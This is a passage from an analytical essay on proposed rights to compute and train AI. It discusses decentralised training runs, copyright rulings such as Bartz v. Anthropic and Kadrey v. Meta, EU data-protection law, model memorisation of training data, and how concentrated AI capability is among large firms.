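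In a small test on Wikipedia text, a model trained with this method on a single machine had a prediction error of 1.359, against about 1.32 for conventional training. A run over the public internet had only got down to 1.811 when it ended, and in simulations the results became much worse when fewer than about 60% of the updates arrived in time. The researchers work for the company developing the method. It would suit home computers very well if it worked at scale, but nobody has shown that it does.

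### The largest shared runs so far

Several groups have trained language models over the internet. The table gives the scores that Lidin and colleagues measured for these models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Random guessing would score about 25%. The compute figures come from the 6 × N × D formula, except the one for Pluralis-8B, which its developers measured.

| Run | Parameters and tokens | Compute in FLOP | Who took part | Result |
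|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion, 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved groups with up to 112 H100 chips | 32.7% on MMLU |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion, 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved groups | 24.2% on MMLU |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion, 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | At least 70 participants | 67.1% on MMLU |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion, 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer cards | Slightly worse than a comparable data-centre run |

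Covenant-72B is the strongest of these by a wide margin. It scored slightly higher than Llama 2 70B on MMLU but lower on several other tests. Meta released Llama 2 70B in 2023, after training it on nearly twice as many tokens. A shared training run in 2026 therefore roughly matched a data-centre model almost three years older.

In a press release, the blockchain company 0G Labs (2026) claims to have trained a larger model before Covenant-72B. It says it trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025, using technology it developed with China Mobile. Parameter count alone doesn't show how much training a model has had. The company has since started retraining the model publicly and has promised to release the weights. Until it does, Covenant-72B is better documented.

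Covenant-72B let anyone join, but each participant was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, a server that costs several hundred thousand dollars. No more than 20 participants contributed to any round. Pluralis-8B comes much closer to the campaigners' ideal. Over 40 days, its contributors did work that would have taken the historian's card about 24 years, and machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run. For each unit of computing power, the pool processed 63% as many tokens as a data centre would have.

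Even so, Pluralis Research, the company behind the run, had a good deal of control. It ran the first and last stages entirely on its own machines and had some machines in each of the remaining stages. A central server checked each newcomer's hardware and software, assigned it to a stage, and could later exclude it by refusing to renew its credentials. Some screening is unavoidable, since a malicious participant could corrupt the model for everyone.

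Contributors don't necessarily get a copy of the model. Avraham and colleagues see an advantage in no participant holding all the weights, because the group can then charge for the model and share the income. That may be a good way to pay for training, but a contributor who wants to run the model privately at home might be unable to download what she helped to train.

### How far behind the frontier they are

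In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of what xAI had used for Grok 4. Covenant-72B falls within that range, and Pluralis-8B used about half the lower figure. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier runs grows about fivefold a year, so the gap has probably widened since.

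The longer record is more encouraging for shared training, whose largest runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020. If that trend and the frontier's both continued, shared runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that the trends will continue, because shared training depends on people supplying the machines. The best precedent it cites is Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak, the project had enough computing power for a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly the scale of GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Bitcoin's network represents about $30 billion of equipment, and the same sum spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, but Bitcoin miners expect to be paid. Epoch AI concludes that shared runs are unlikely to match the frontier this decade.

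Kryś and colleagues also expect large companies to stay ahead, because these companies can adopt any method that makes communication more efficient and use it on far more chips. For example, a company can link its data centres with the same method that volunteers use to link their home computers.

A volunteer run as large as Folding@home would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and it isn't obvious who would have the legal duties. The Commission's guidelines suggest that the coordinator of a joint project will usually count as the provider. That would make Pluralis Research responsible for a run like its own, while someone who lent a graphics card would probably have no duties. If a future network had no coordinator, regulators would have trouble finding anyone to hold responsible. Biden's rule on clusters would not have covered such a network, because it applied only to machines in one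 data centre.

For now, a researcher who wants to work on a large open model is better off relying on a donor than on volunteers. Open Athena is training Marin, a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters, on chips paid for by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori. Marin uses 23 billion parameters for each token and was due to finish training on 18 trillion tokens on 1 December 2026. The full run requires about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B. The project publishes its weights, code, data recipe and training logs, so outsiders can study how the model was developed. But its scale depends on a gift, which a negative right to train would not oblige anyone to make.

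Shared fine-tuning is much easier than shared training from scratch. If the ten historians each have a suitable card, they can divide the 33 hours of work and finish in an afternoon. They only have to exchange their adapters, and an 84-megabyte file takes about 11 seconds to upload at 60 megabits per second, whereas the full model would take over half an hour. They don't have to share their letters or interviews, and Kryś and colleagues consider this kind of privacy a possible strength of decentralised training. The protection isn't complete, because a skilled recipient can sometimes reconstruct pieces of text from the updates. The historians would have to trust one another, or add random noise to the updates and accept a slightly worse model.

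## Training on other people's works and personal data

The ten historians own the paper their letters are written on, but the copyright mostly belongs to the people who wrote them or to the writers' heirs. In Britain, an unpublished letter from 1840 normally stays in copyright until the end of 2039. Data-protection law also complicates the use of the interviews, because it gives living people some control over information about them.

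A statute like Montana's does not change intellectual property law, so anyone who wants to train on other people's work still has to rely on copyright's exceptions.

### What American courts have decided

American law allows copying without permission if it is fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the work's market. The purpose counts in the defendant's favour if it is transformative, meaning that it differs from the original's purpose.

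In Bartz v. Anthropic, three authors sued over books used to train Claude. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that the training was "exceedingly transformative" and a fair use, according to his summary, which Barry Sookman (2025) reproduces. He also allowed Anthropic to scan print books it had bought. But the company had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries and kept them in a permanent collection, which he held was not fair use. He added that pirating a book is infringement even if the copier trains on it and deletes it at once, but said he "need not decide" the case on that rule because Anthropic had kept its copies (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025). His reasoning suggests that a hobbyist who trains on pirated novels and then deletes them would still infringe, but he did not rule on that situation.

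Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over its copying of authors' works. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the deal in July 2026 (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). It covers about 482,000 works and should pay about $3,127 after costs for each work claimed. National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) explains that authors gave up claims only over past copying of the listed works, so they can still sue over what Claude writes or over new copying from 25 August 2025 onwards. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that two groups of lawyers filed appeals in August and that an objecting author also tried to appeal, which could delay the payments.

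Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in Kadrey v. Meta, a suit by thirteen authors over the Llama models. Like Alsup, he found the training highly transformative. McDermott Will & Emery notes that in tests, Llama never reproduced more than 50 tokens from any of the authors' books. But Chhabria worried about what he called market dilution, in which a model floods the market with competing books that don't copy anyone's sentences. The authors lost because they had too little evidence of this dilution. According to Publishers Weekly, he stressed that he was not declaring Meta's training lawful.

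The two judges disagreed most clearly about competition. Alsup compared the authors' complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well, since those children may grow up to write competing books. Chhabria thought the comparison was poor, because teaching children to write doesn't let one person produce countless books with hardly any effort. His view seems closer to what worries authors. It also makes the scale of use relevant, since a model that one historian uses at home won't flood any market.

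The Kadrey authors have to wait to appeal because Chhabria wants to send the question to the appeals court together with other cases, according to Weld (2026), *Authors Must Wait To Appeal Meta AI Order In 'Tidy Package'*. Meanwhile they are pursuing Meta over its alleged use of BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people usually upload pieces of a file to others while downloading it. AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc* reports that a hearing was due in February 2027. A film producer is also suing Meta over BitTorrent, and the judge let that suit proceed because the alleged downloading and sharing would be infringement in themselves, according to Mondaq's *From Pillow Talk To Court Talk*. A hobbyist who collected training data this way could face the same claim, even if the training itself was fair use.

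Developers did worse in the first appeal. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a legal search tool to compete with Westlaw, a research service whose editors write short summaries of points of law, called headnotes. Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, refused ROSS a licence, so ROSS trained its tool on memos that a contractor had made from the headnotes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025) and five library and public-interest groups supported ROSS on appeal. In September 2026 the Third Circuit ruled against ROSS. As National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* explains, the court found the use "minimally transformative, at best" because ROSS wanted to replace Westlaw and could have trained on the judges' opinions, which are free.

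The court also treated the loss of potential licence fees from AI developers as harm to Thomson Reuters' market. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) points out that this is hard to reconcile with the Californian rulings. Chhabria had called the argument circular, because a developer owes a fee only if the use isn't fair, which is what the court has to decide. The Third Circuit didn't discuss this, and it distinguished ROSS's tool from models that generate new text.

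No appeals court has yet ruled in a case about chatbots. A New York judge is considering OpenAI's case, and a California judge heard arguments in October 2026 about Anthropic's use of song lyrics. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, music publishers square off on ‘fair use’ defence*, the music publishers' lawyer said users had asked Claude for nearly 120,000 new lyrics in six months, but the judge questioned whether this threatened the market for existing songs.

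An American historian who trained a model on old family letters would have a fairly good case for fair use, because nobody sells licences to train on such letters and her model doesn't compete with them. The letters are unpublished, which counts against her. The US Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* records that the creative nature of the books counted less heavily against Meta because they were already published. The office itself concluded in May 2025 that non-commercial research is likely to be fair use if the model doesn't reproduce the works.

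### Exceptions in Europe and Japan

Other countries have written exceptions for computer analysis into their copyright statutes, so someone training a model there doesn't have to predict how a judge will weigh the four fair use factors.

| Law | Who may copy works for analysis | How a copyright owner can object |
|---|---|---|
| EU, scientific research | Research organisations, libraries, museums and archives with lawful access | No opt-out |
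| EU, general | Anyone with lawful access | Reserve the right in advance |
| United Kingdom | Anyone with lawful access, for non-commercial research only | No opt-out, and a contract can't forbid it |
| Japan | Anyone whose purpose is not to enjoy the work | Show that the copying does unreasonable harm |

The European rules come from a 2019 directive on text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The historian isn't a research organisation, but a county museum that trained the model for her might qualify. Under the general exception, she would have to leave out any work whose owner had opted out. For works online, the opt-out should be machine-readable. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeal court ruled against a photographer partly because the website with his picture had banned automated copying only in ordinary prose. The opt-out protects a newspaper that controls its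 own site much better than it protects an illustrator whose pictures appear on a hundred sites run by other people.

Japan's exception, in force since 2019, has no opt-out. It allows copying if the purpose isn't for anyone to enjoy the thoughts or feelings the work expresses, and it lists data analysis as an example. In 2024 the country's cultural affairs agency issued guidance that the exception doesn't cover fine-tuning a model on a few works in order to reproduce their creative expression. So the historian could train a model to decipher a clerk's abbreviations, but a fan couldn't rely on the exception to train one that redraws a favourite comic. This is a sensible place to draw the line, although a court may struggle to establish what a person meant to do with a model.

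### What permission costs

Suppose a hobbyist wants to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model on fifty recent crime novels of 130,000 tokens each. Three passes over the novels would take less than seven hours on her graphics card and use about a dollar's worth of electricity. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered its authors a deal in which a technology company would pay $5,000 a title for a three-year licence, with half going to the author. At that price, licensing fifty novels would cost $250,000.

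A large developer pays far more in total but can spread the cost over millions of customers. It also has lawyers to negotiate, whereas a publisher may not answer the hobbyist's email. Even Meta abandoned its attempt to license books because it proved harder than expected. The historian would struggle to find the heirs of several hundred letter-writers.

Under Alsup's ruling, the hobbyist could train more cheaply by buying the novels second-hand and scanning them, which might cost $500 and take a few weekends. If other courts agree with him, most of the cost of lawful training will be buying copies, and individuals will be able to afford modest projects.

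A lawsuit would be harder to afford. American courts can award between $750 and $150,000 for each registered work that someone wilfully infringes, which comes to between $37,500 and $7.5 million for the fifty novels. Even a defendant who would win may run out of money before the case ends. ROSS closed in 2021, five years before the appeal court ruled, and blamed the cost of the lawsuit, according to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026).

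### The creators' case

Many writers and artists see a right to train as a right to take from them. The manifesto *Control Your Persona* states, "We are human beings, not training data", and demands that developers get permission and pay. Owning a printing press does not entitle someone to print another person's book. Similarly, a novelist loses nothing if other people can use computers without state interference, but she would lose her current power to refuse or charge if they had a right to train on her novels.

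The settlement shows that copyright protects this power imperfectly. Authors generally have to share each payment equally with their publisher if the publishing contract is still in force. Writer Beware calculates that the publisher Bloomsbury could collect about $21 million. Some authors will get nothing for books that Anthropic pirated, because their publishers never registered the copyright.

The manifesto also goes well beyond copyright by claiming that people own the ways they write and draw. Copyright doesn't protect style, and a law that did would prevent young painters from imitating older ones, as painters always have. The creators' case is strongest where a model replaces a particular person. Someone with one graphics card can train an adapter on forty pictures by a living illustrator and give it away, and her clients may then stop hiring her. This harm doesn't depend on the trainer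 being a large company, so an exemption for individuals would not address it.

### How a model remembers and guesses

Training rewards a model for predicting the next token correctly. A model can predict most sentences by learning general patterns, but no pattern predicts a phone number, so the model has to memorise it. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 600 passages of training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by generating large amounts of text and selecting passages to which the model assigned unusually high probability. One contained a person's name, address and telephone number. Later tests showed that larger models memorise more, and that models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in the training data.

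An owner can measure this by planting a fake secret in the training data, such as "the door code is 4719". After training, she ranks all 10,000 possible codes from most to least likely according to the model. The secret's exposure is log2(10,000) − log2(rank). If the model hasn't memorized the planted code at all, the code should rank near the middle, for an exposure of about 1. If it ranks first, its exposure is 13.3, and a stranger could probably extract it.

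A model can also infer facts that nobody wrote down, even if names are removed from its training data. In 2023 researchers at ETH Zurich gave GPT-4 comments from the discussion site Reddit and asked it to guess the writers' location, income, sex and other traits. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one example, a complaint about waiting to make a "hook turn" at a junction suggested that the writer lived in Melbourne, where that manoeuvre is common.

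European authorities disagree about whether a model's weights contain the material it has memorised. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics and that the data-mining exception didn't cover them. A week earlier, an English judge had ruled that an image generator's weights were not an infringing copy of anyone's pictures. Data-protection regulators had split in a similar way in 2024. Hamburg's regulator argued in July that a language model doesn't store personal data, while in December the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, said a model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it is insignificant. The board's approach is better because people can test whether a model's data can be extracted.

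### What data-protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost any use of information about an identifiable living person. Anyone using such information needs one of six legal grounds. *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era* (King and Meinhardt, 2024) calls consent the strictest, since people can withdraw it, and legitimate interest the most permissive. To use legitimate interest, a developer has to show that the training is necessary for a lawful aim and that the interests of the people in the data don't outweigh that aim. In May 2025 a Cologne court refused to stop Meta from relying on legitimate interest to train on adults' public posts.

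The law also limits the reuse of data for a new purpose. A hospital that collected records to treat patients can't automatically train a model on them. Patients may ask for their data to be deleted, which is easy in a database but hard in a model, because the influence of one person's data is spread over billions of weights. The sure way to remove it is to retrain the model without that data. A developer can prepare by training separate parts of the model on separate slices of the data, so that a deletion requires retraining only one part, but this usually makes the model less accurate. Many companies instead block the model from mentioning the person, which leaves the weights unchanged.

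The GDPR does not apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity". This exemption gives an individual more freedom to train than anything in a right-to-compute bill, but it is narrow. In 2003 the EU's highest court held that it did not cover a Swedish parish volunteer who put details about her colleagues on a public web page.

The United States has no general federal privacy statute, and state laws mostly cover businesses above a certain size. Montana's Consumer Data Privacy Act generally applies only to businesses that handle the data of at least 25,000 residents, so it would not cover the historian.

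King and Meinhardt doubt that individual rights are enough even in Europe, because the harm from mass data collection falls on society as a whole. They want companies to collect data only from people who have opted in.

### A family's messages

Suppose a man in Dublin exports fifteen years of his family's group chat, about 60,000 messages from twelve people, to train a model that can reproduce his late mother's recipes and jokes. At 20 tokens a message, three passes through the chat take about 72 minutes on his graphics card, and his brother is delighted with the result.

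So far he has probably not broken any data-protection rules, because the household exemption covers a family project on his own machine. His relatives own the copyright in their longer messages, but they are unlikely to sue.

Then he publishes the adapter online so that others can copy his method. The exemption no longer protects him, and he needs a legal ground for each living person the messages describe. His sister had written about her depression. Health data has extra protection, so he would normally need her explicit consent to publish it. Arguing that the adapter is only a list of numbers would fail under the board's test if a stranger could type the sister's name and get her diagnosis back, which is quite likely after three training passes over a small collection.

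If she asks him to delete her data, he can retrain in about an hour, far more easily than OpenAI could. Removing the messages she sent isn't enough, because her relatives also wrote about her. He must also take reasonable steps to tell others who have published the adapter that she wants it erased, but he can't retrieve the copies already on strangers' computers.

He could have trained with differential privacy, a method that limits how much any one message can change the model and adds random noise. It guarantees that including a message makes any given result at most e^ε times as likely, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy, and ε = 1 gives a factor of 2.7. If ten messages mention the diagnosis, the guarantee for all ten together weakens to a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, which is almost no protection. Hiding everything about one of only twelve people would take so much noise that the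 model would be useless. He would do better to publish his code and share the adapter only with his family.

If he lived in Montana, the state's privacy act wouldn't apply to him. His sister could sue him for publicising private facts, but she would have to show that the disclosure was highly offensive and reached the public at large. An adapter that forty people downloaded might not meet the second requirement.

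### Would a right to compute weaken privacy law?

The Montana Legislature defined computational resources to include any tool that facilitates the "use of information and data". Businesses now use personal data almost entirely on computers, so a company could argue that every privacy rule restricts its use of a computational resource and must pass the strictest test.

American companies have already used the First Amendment in this way. Vermont barred pharmacies from selling records of each doctor's prescriptions for use in marketing, and barred drug companies from marketing with them, unless the doctor agreed. Researchers could still get the records. In Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011), the Supreme Court struck down the law six to three. The majority held that creating and sharing information is speech, and objected that Vermont had singled out one kind of speaker and one kind of message. It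 suggested that a broader law, allowing disclosure only in a few narrow circumstances, would have been easier to defend. Justice Breyer, dissenting, saw the law as ordinary business regulation.

Sorrell therefore leaves room for privacy laws that treat everyone alike. In 2021 an Illinois judge refused to dismiss a suit against Clearview AI, which had built a face-recognition service using photographs from the internet. The judge applied intermediate scrutiny to the state's law requiring companies to get consent before scanning someone's face. But when Montana's act applies, a law that treats everyone alike faces the same strict test as one aimed at a single industry.

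The state's first reply is that a privacy act passed by the legislature is mostly safe, because one ordinary statute doesn't control another. Legislators extended the Consumer Data Privacy Act to smaller businesses weeks after the Right to Compute Act took effect, so a court would be very unlikely to find that the Right to Compute Act had made such privacy laws unenforceable. Daniel Zolnikov sponsored both the Right to Compute Act and the original privacy act in 2023, so he presumably saw no conflict between them.

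City ordinances are more exposed to challenge. Suppose Billings forbids shops to scan customers' faces without consent. Privacy isn't among the four interests the Act lists, though the one about deceiving the public would cover a shop that lied about its cameras. But the list isn't exhaustive, and Montana's constitution says that privacy "shall not be infringed without the showing of a compelling state interest". That clause mainly restrains the government, but it would make it hard for a judge to treat privacy as a minor concern.

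The shop would have a better chance on narrow tailoring. It could argue that a sign at the door and an opt-out form would protect customers with less interference. This argument worked in 1999, when a federal appeals court threw out a rule requiring telephone companies to get customers' consent before using their calling records for marketing, because the regulator hadn't shown that an opt-out would fail. But another court upheld a similar consent rule ten years later. Billings could reply that few shoppers read signs and that customers can't change their faces after a leak. The city might well win, but a small city may decide that the case isn't worth the cost.

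The objection is therefore overstated for state privacy statutes but reasonable for local rules, especially those requiring advance consent, which King and Meinhardt recommend. It would be much stronger against the 2025 petition's proposed constitutional amendment, which has no stated exceptions and could override state and federal privacy statutes.

Legislators could fix the problem in the ordinary bills by adding a clause that exempts rules that protect people other than the computer's owner from misuse of information about them. Montana's act expressly protects copyright and patent owners, but has no similar provision for people described in data. With the added clause, Billings could regulate the shop's cameras but couldn't cite privacy to inspect what people run on their own machines.

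## Whether these rights would reduce concentration of AI capability

The main argument for the four rights is that they would stop a few companies and governments from controlling the strongest AI. The rights would probably do little to spread the chips, data centres and money that the strongest models require. They could do more to protect the weaker models people can already run themselves, which limit a dominant provider's ability to abuse its position.

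Concentration of AI capability can mean control by a few companies over chips, data centers, funding for training, data, or the apps through which people use models. A right that reduces one kind of concentration may have no effect on another.

### Who holds what

Nvidia sells most of the specialised chips that run AI. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud businesses, accounted for $60.1 billion of the data-centre revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. The segment that includes gaming cards brought in $9.8 billion.

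Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same amount of low-precision arithmetic per second. Google alone holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, and Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* attributes about three quarters of Google's share to Google-designed chips. A negative right would stop a state from forbidding the historian to buy a graphics card, but it wouldn't lower the price or get her one sooner.

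Four of those five companies also dominate spending on data centres. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts over $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* cites a Financial Times total of $207 billion, and the difference seems to come from Amazon's leases. The companies expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year: about $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. Not all of this is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses, but its cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion it spent in the third quarter.

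The largest single site is probably New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that it has about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment, as much as a million home computers drawing a kilowatt each. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has about 824. Roughly one in five of these estimates is off by a factor of more than 1.4, so the order could be wrong. Colossus 2 cost about $35.8 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). By Epoch AI's count, the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

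Local law delays data centre construction, as the disputes in Montana and Ohio show. A right to compute might therefore get more data centres built, but mostly for those who can already afford one.

Training budgets are nearly as unequal. The table gives December 2025 estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which combine research, training and inference.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
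|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI has since committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the company's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. Both companies rent nearly all their hardware, so a developer can reach the frontier without owning a data centre. Epoch AI also thinks that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the frontier developers. A newcomer could in principle rent some of that compute, but would have difficulty paying for it.

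The cost of a model's final training run understates that difficulty. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only about a tenth of it on the final runs of models it released. The rest went on experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million and $216 million over roughly comparable twelve-month periods, with final runs accounting for 23% and 12%. Staff are also a large expense. In an earlier study, Epoch AI found that research staff made up 29–49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4. A right to train would not reduce any of these costs, and American law does not currently require a licence that such a right could remove.

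Data is harder to count. OpenAI has around a billion users, whose conversations are training material that competitors can't download. Cochrane, Prewitt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Associational Data Rights* that people and companies produce such data together, but that whichever company captures it sets the terms for everyone else. A right to train would not oblige OpenAI to share any of it. Still, data is the one layer where an individual may hold something that no laboratory has. The historian's archive isn't on the internet, so if she keeps it off hosted services, nobody else can train on it without asking her.

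The last layer is distribution, or how a model reaches its users. Marciniak's *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how one company can own the cloud, the model, the office software and the operating system, then use what it learns from customers to improve all of them. Owning the channel also lets a company exclude rivals. In October 2025 Meta, which owns WhatsApp, announced that it would ban other companies' general-purpose chatbots from the app's business service, while its own assistant stayed. That December, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban in Italy. A right against the state would not have helped the excluded companies, because the state was already opposing the ban.

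### The argument from licensing to competition

Supporters of these rights usually argue that if governments may not require a licence to own computers or to train and run models, they can't create a barrier that only large companies can cross. Smaller competitors and open-weight developers would then survive, which would let users leave a provider they dislike and prevent any single company or government from cutting off everyone's access to AI.

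The first step rests on the theory of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms often want regulation because it keeps newcomers out. Campaigners can point to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that he favored creating an agency to license AI development above a certain scale.

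A rule can favour large firms even if none of them asked for it, because many compliance costs are the same whatever the size of the firm. Suppose a licence costs $5 million in lawyers, tests and paperwork. That is 0.1% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, 3.5% of what MiniMax spent, and half the budget of a university spin-off with $10 million. There is some evidence of this effect from privacy law. When the GDPR took effect in 2018, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside technology companies websites used. Within a week, websites had cut their use of them by 15%, and they were more likely to drop small ones, which made the market about 17% more concentrated. This supports the general mechanism, but we can't use it to estimate how large the effect would be in AI, because the GDPR isn't a licensing law and web advertising is a different market.

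The history of AI bills fits the theory less well. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, although its size would have made compliance easier for it than for a start-up. California's later law reserves its heavier duties for the largest developers, which is roughly the opposite of what a legislature captured by those developers would write. Large companies probably support or oppose a rule depending on whether it would require them to change anything. The first step in the campaigners' argument is therefore sound as a warning about licences, but it doesn't describe most of the laws now in force.

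Freedom from licensing can't be the main thing that sustains open models, which weakens the next step in the argument, from the absence of licensing to the survival of open models. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, where they have flourished under stricter rules than in the United States. Since 2023, companies there have had to register generative AI services with the government and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. Open models need someone who is willing to pay for training and then give the result away.

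The terms of a licence matter more than whether one is required. A rule that required approval before anyone published weights would burden open developers most, and several bills now in Congress could have that effect. State right-to-compute statutes wouldn't protect open models from such a federal law.

Where open models survive, they make it easier to leave a provider, because several companies can host the same model. But Marciniak cautions that a choice of models may conceal a shared dependence, because they may all run on one company's cloud or chips. The leading developers depend on one another in this way. For example, SpaceXAI, whose Grok models compete with Claude, rents Anthropic some of the chips that Claude runs on.

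Leaving a provider is also much harder for an organisation than for one person. A hospital that has built its records system, security checks and staff training around one provider would need months to switch, even if an equally good model were free. Marciniak thinks private power over AI is most dangerous when people need the service, can't easily replace the provider, and can't see how it makes decisions or get those decisions reviewed. Open weights mainly make the provider easier to replace, but they don't make a closed company's decisions more visible or let its customers appeal them.

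The claim about the switch is the strongest part of the argument, because nobody can easily recall weights that thousands of people have copied. But this protects only models already published.

### Money, large firms and the strongest models

The most obvious objection is that cost is a much larger barrier than law. The four companies' planned spending for 2026 is more than 5,000 times what MiniMax spent on research compute in a year. Even if every government abolished its AI rules, building another Colossus 2 would still cost $35.8 billion. Training over the internet would not let volunteers overcome this barrier either, because their largest training runs are still far smaller than those at the frontier.

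A right that companies can claim may even protect the largest of them. Suppose a Montana city allowed a company to build a 1,000-megawatt data centre on condition that it reserved 2% of its computers, at cost, for libraries, schools and local firms. At the density of Colossus 2, that would be more than 23,000 H100-equivalents, enough to greatly expand what small organisations in the state could do. The Right to Compute Act lists a permit "condition" among the government actions it restricts, and its list of government interests doesn't include reducing concentration. The company could challenge the condition, and the city would have to persuade a judge that spreading access to computing is an interest of the highest order. The company might accept the condition anyway to get its permit, but the Act would strengthen its bargaining position.

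A software company has used the First Amendment in a similar way. In a case against Arizona, it cited Junger, a precedent about a professor's website, to defend its control over car dealers' data. The company lost, but Montana's test for government restrictions is much stricter than the one the court applied.

Legislators could avoid most of this problem by giving the right only to natural persons and small organisations, or by listing the promotion of competition as a compelling interest.

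For people worried about very powerful AI, the main objection is that sharing weaker models doesn't share control of the strongest. Someone who downloads GLM-5.3 gets the product of Z.ai's research, but not the failed experiments, the staff who learnt from them or the chips needed to make a successor. Meanwhile, the leading developers use their best models to build the next ones. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. If those agents speed up research, the companies with the best models may get further ahead, and the capabilities that open models provide would matter less even as those models improved.

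### What a fallback is worth

An open-weight model that trails the best hosted model by a few months can still limit the prices and terms a provider can impose, even on customers who never use the open model. Suppose a translation agency gets $1,000 a month of value from the best hosted model. With no alternative, the agency would tolerate any price up to $1,000, or equally burdensome terms. If an open-weight model would be worth $800 a month to the agency and cost $50 a month to run, the agency would come out $750 ahead by using it. The provider then can't charge more than $250 a month without losing the customer.

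The benefit depends heavily on the job. If the open model were worth only $200 to the agency, the provider could charge $850. A provider therefore has more power over a bank's security team, for which a six-month lag matters, than over the historian.

The argument also applies to political control. If a government pressured the main chatbot companies to give a flattering account of a war, anyone with an old model on their own computer could compare the answers. That model would lack information about recent events and might be biased, but the government couldn't secretly change it. A negative right is an appropriate tool against a state that wants a monopoly on AI, because it restricts what the state can do.

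Supporters can fairly add that one large barrier does not justify building another. Capital may also become less of an obstacle. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion, and that Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. If investors lost patience, some of those data centres might be rented out or sold at low prices. Marciniak points out that the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s left useful infrastructure when share prices fell. A similar crash might spread computing power more than any statute on rights would, though Google and Amazon could probably survive it better than their smaller competitors.

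The evidence that followers can catch up cheaply is thin. A company that can learn from the leaders should need fewer experiments, so final training runs should take up a larger share of its research compute. Denain and Wu find this pattern at MiniMax but not at Z.ai, and they consider the evidence inconclusive. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. If this is true, MiniMax learnt partly by querying a closed model.

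On balance, these rights seem to be a reasonable way to preserve the fallback but a poor way to narrow the gap. Narrowing it requires considering measures that provide resources or impose obligations on companies.

### Measures that give people something

| Measure | How it would spread capability | Rough cost | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public computing programmes | Researchers and small firms apply for time on publicly funded machines | $2.6 billion over six years in the American plan | Government agencies and their committees |
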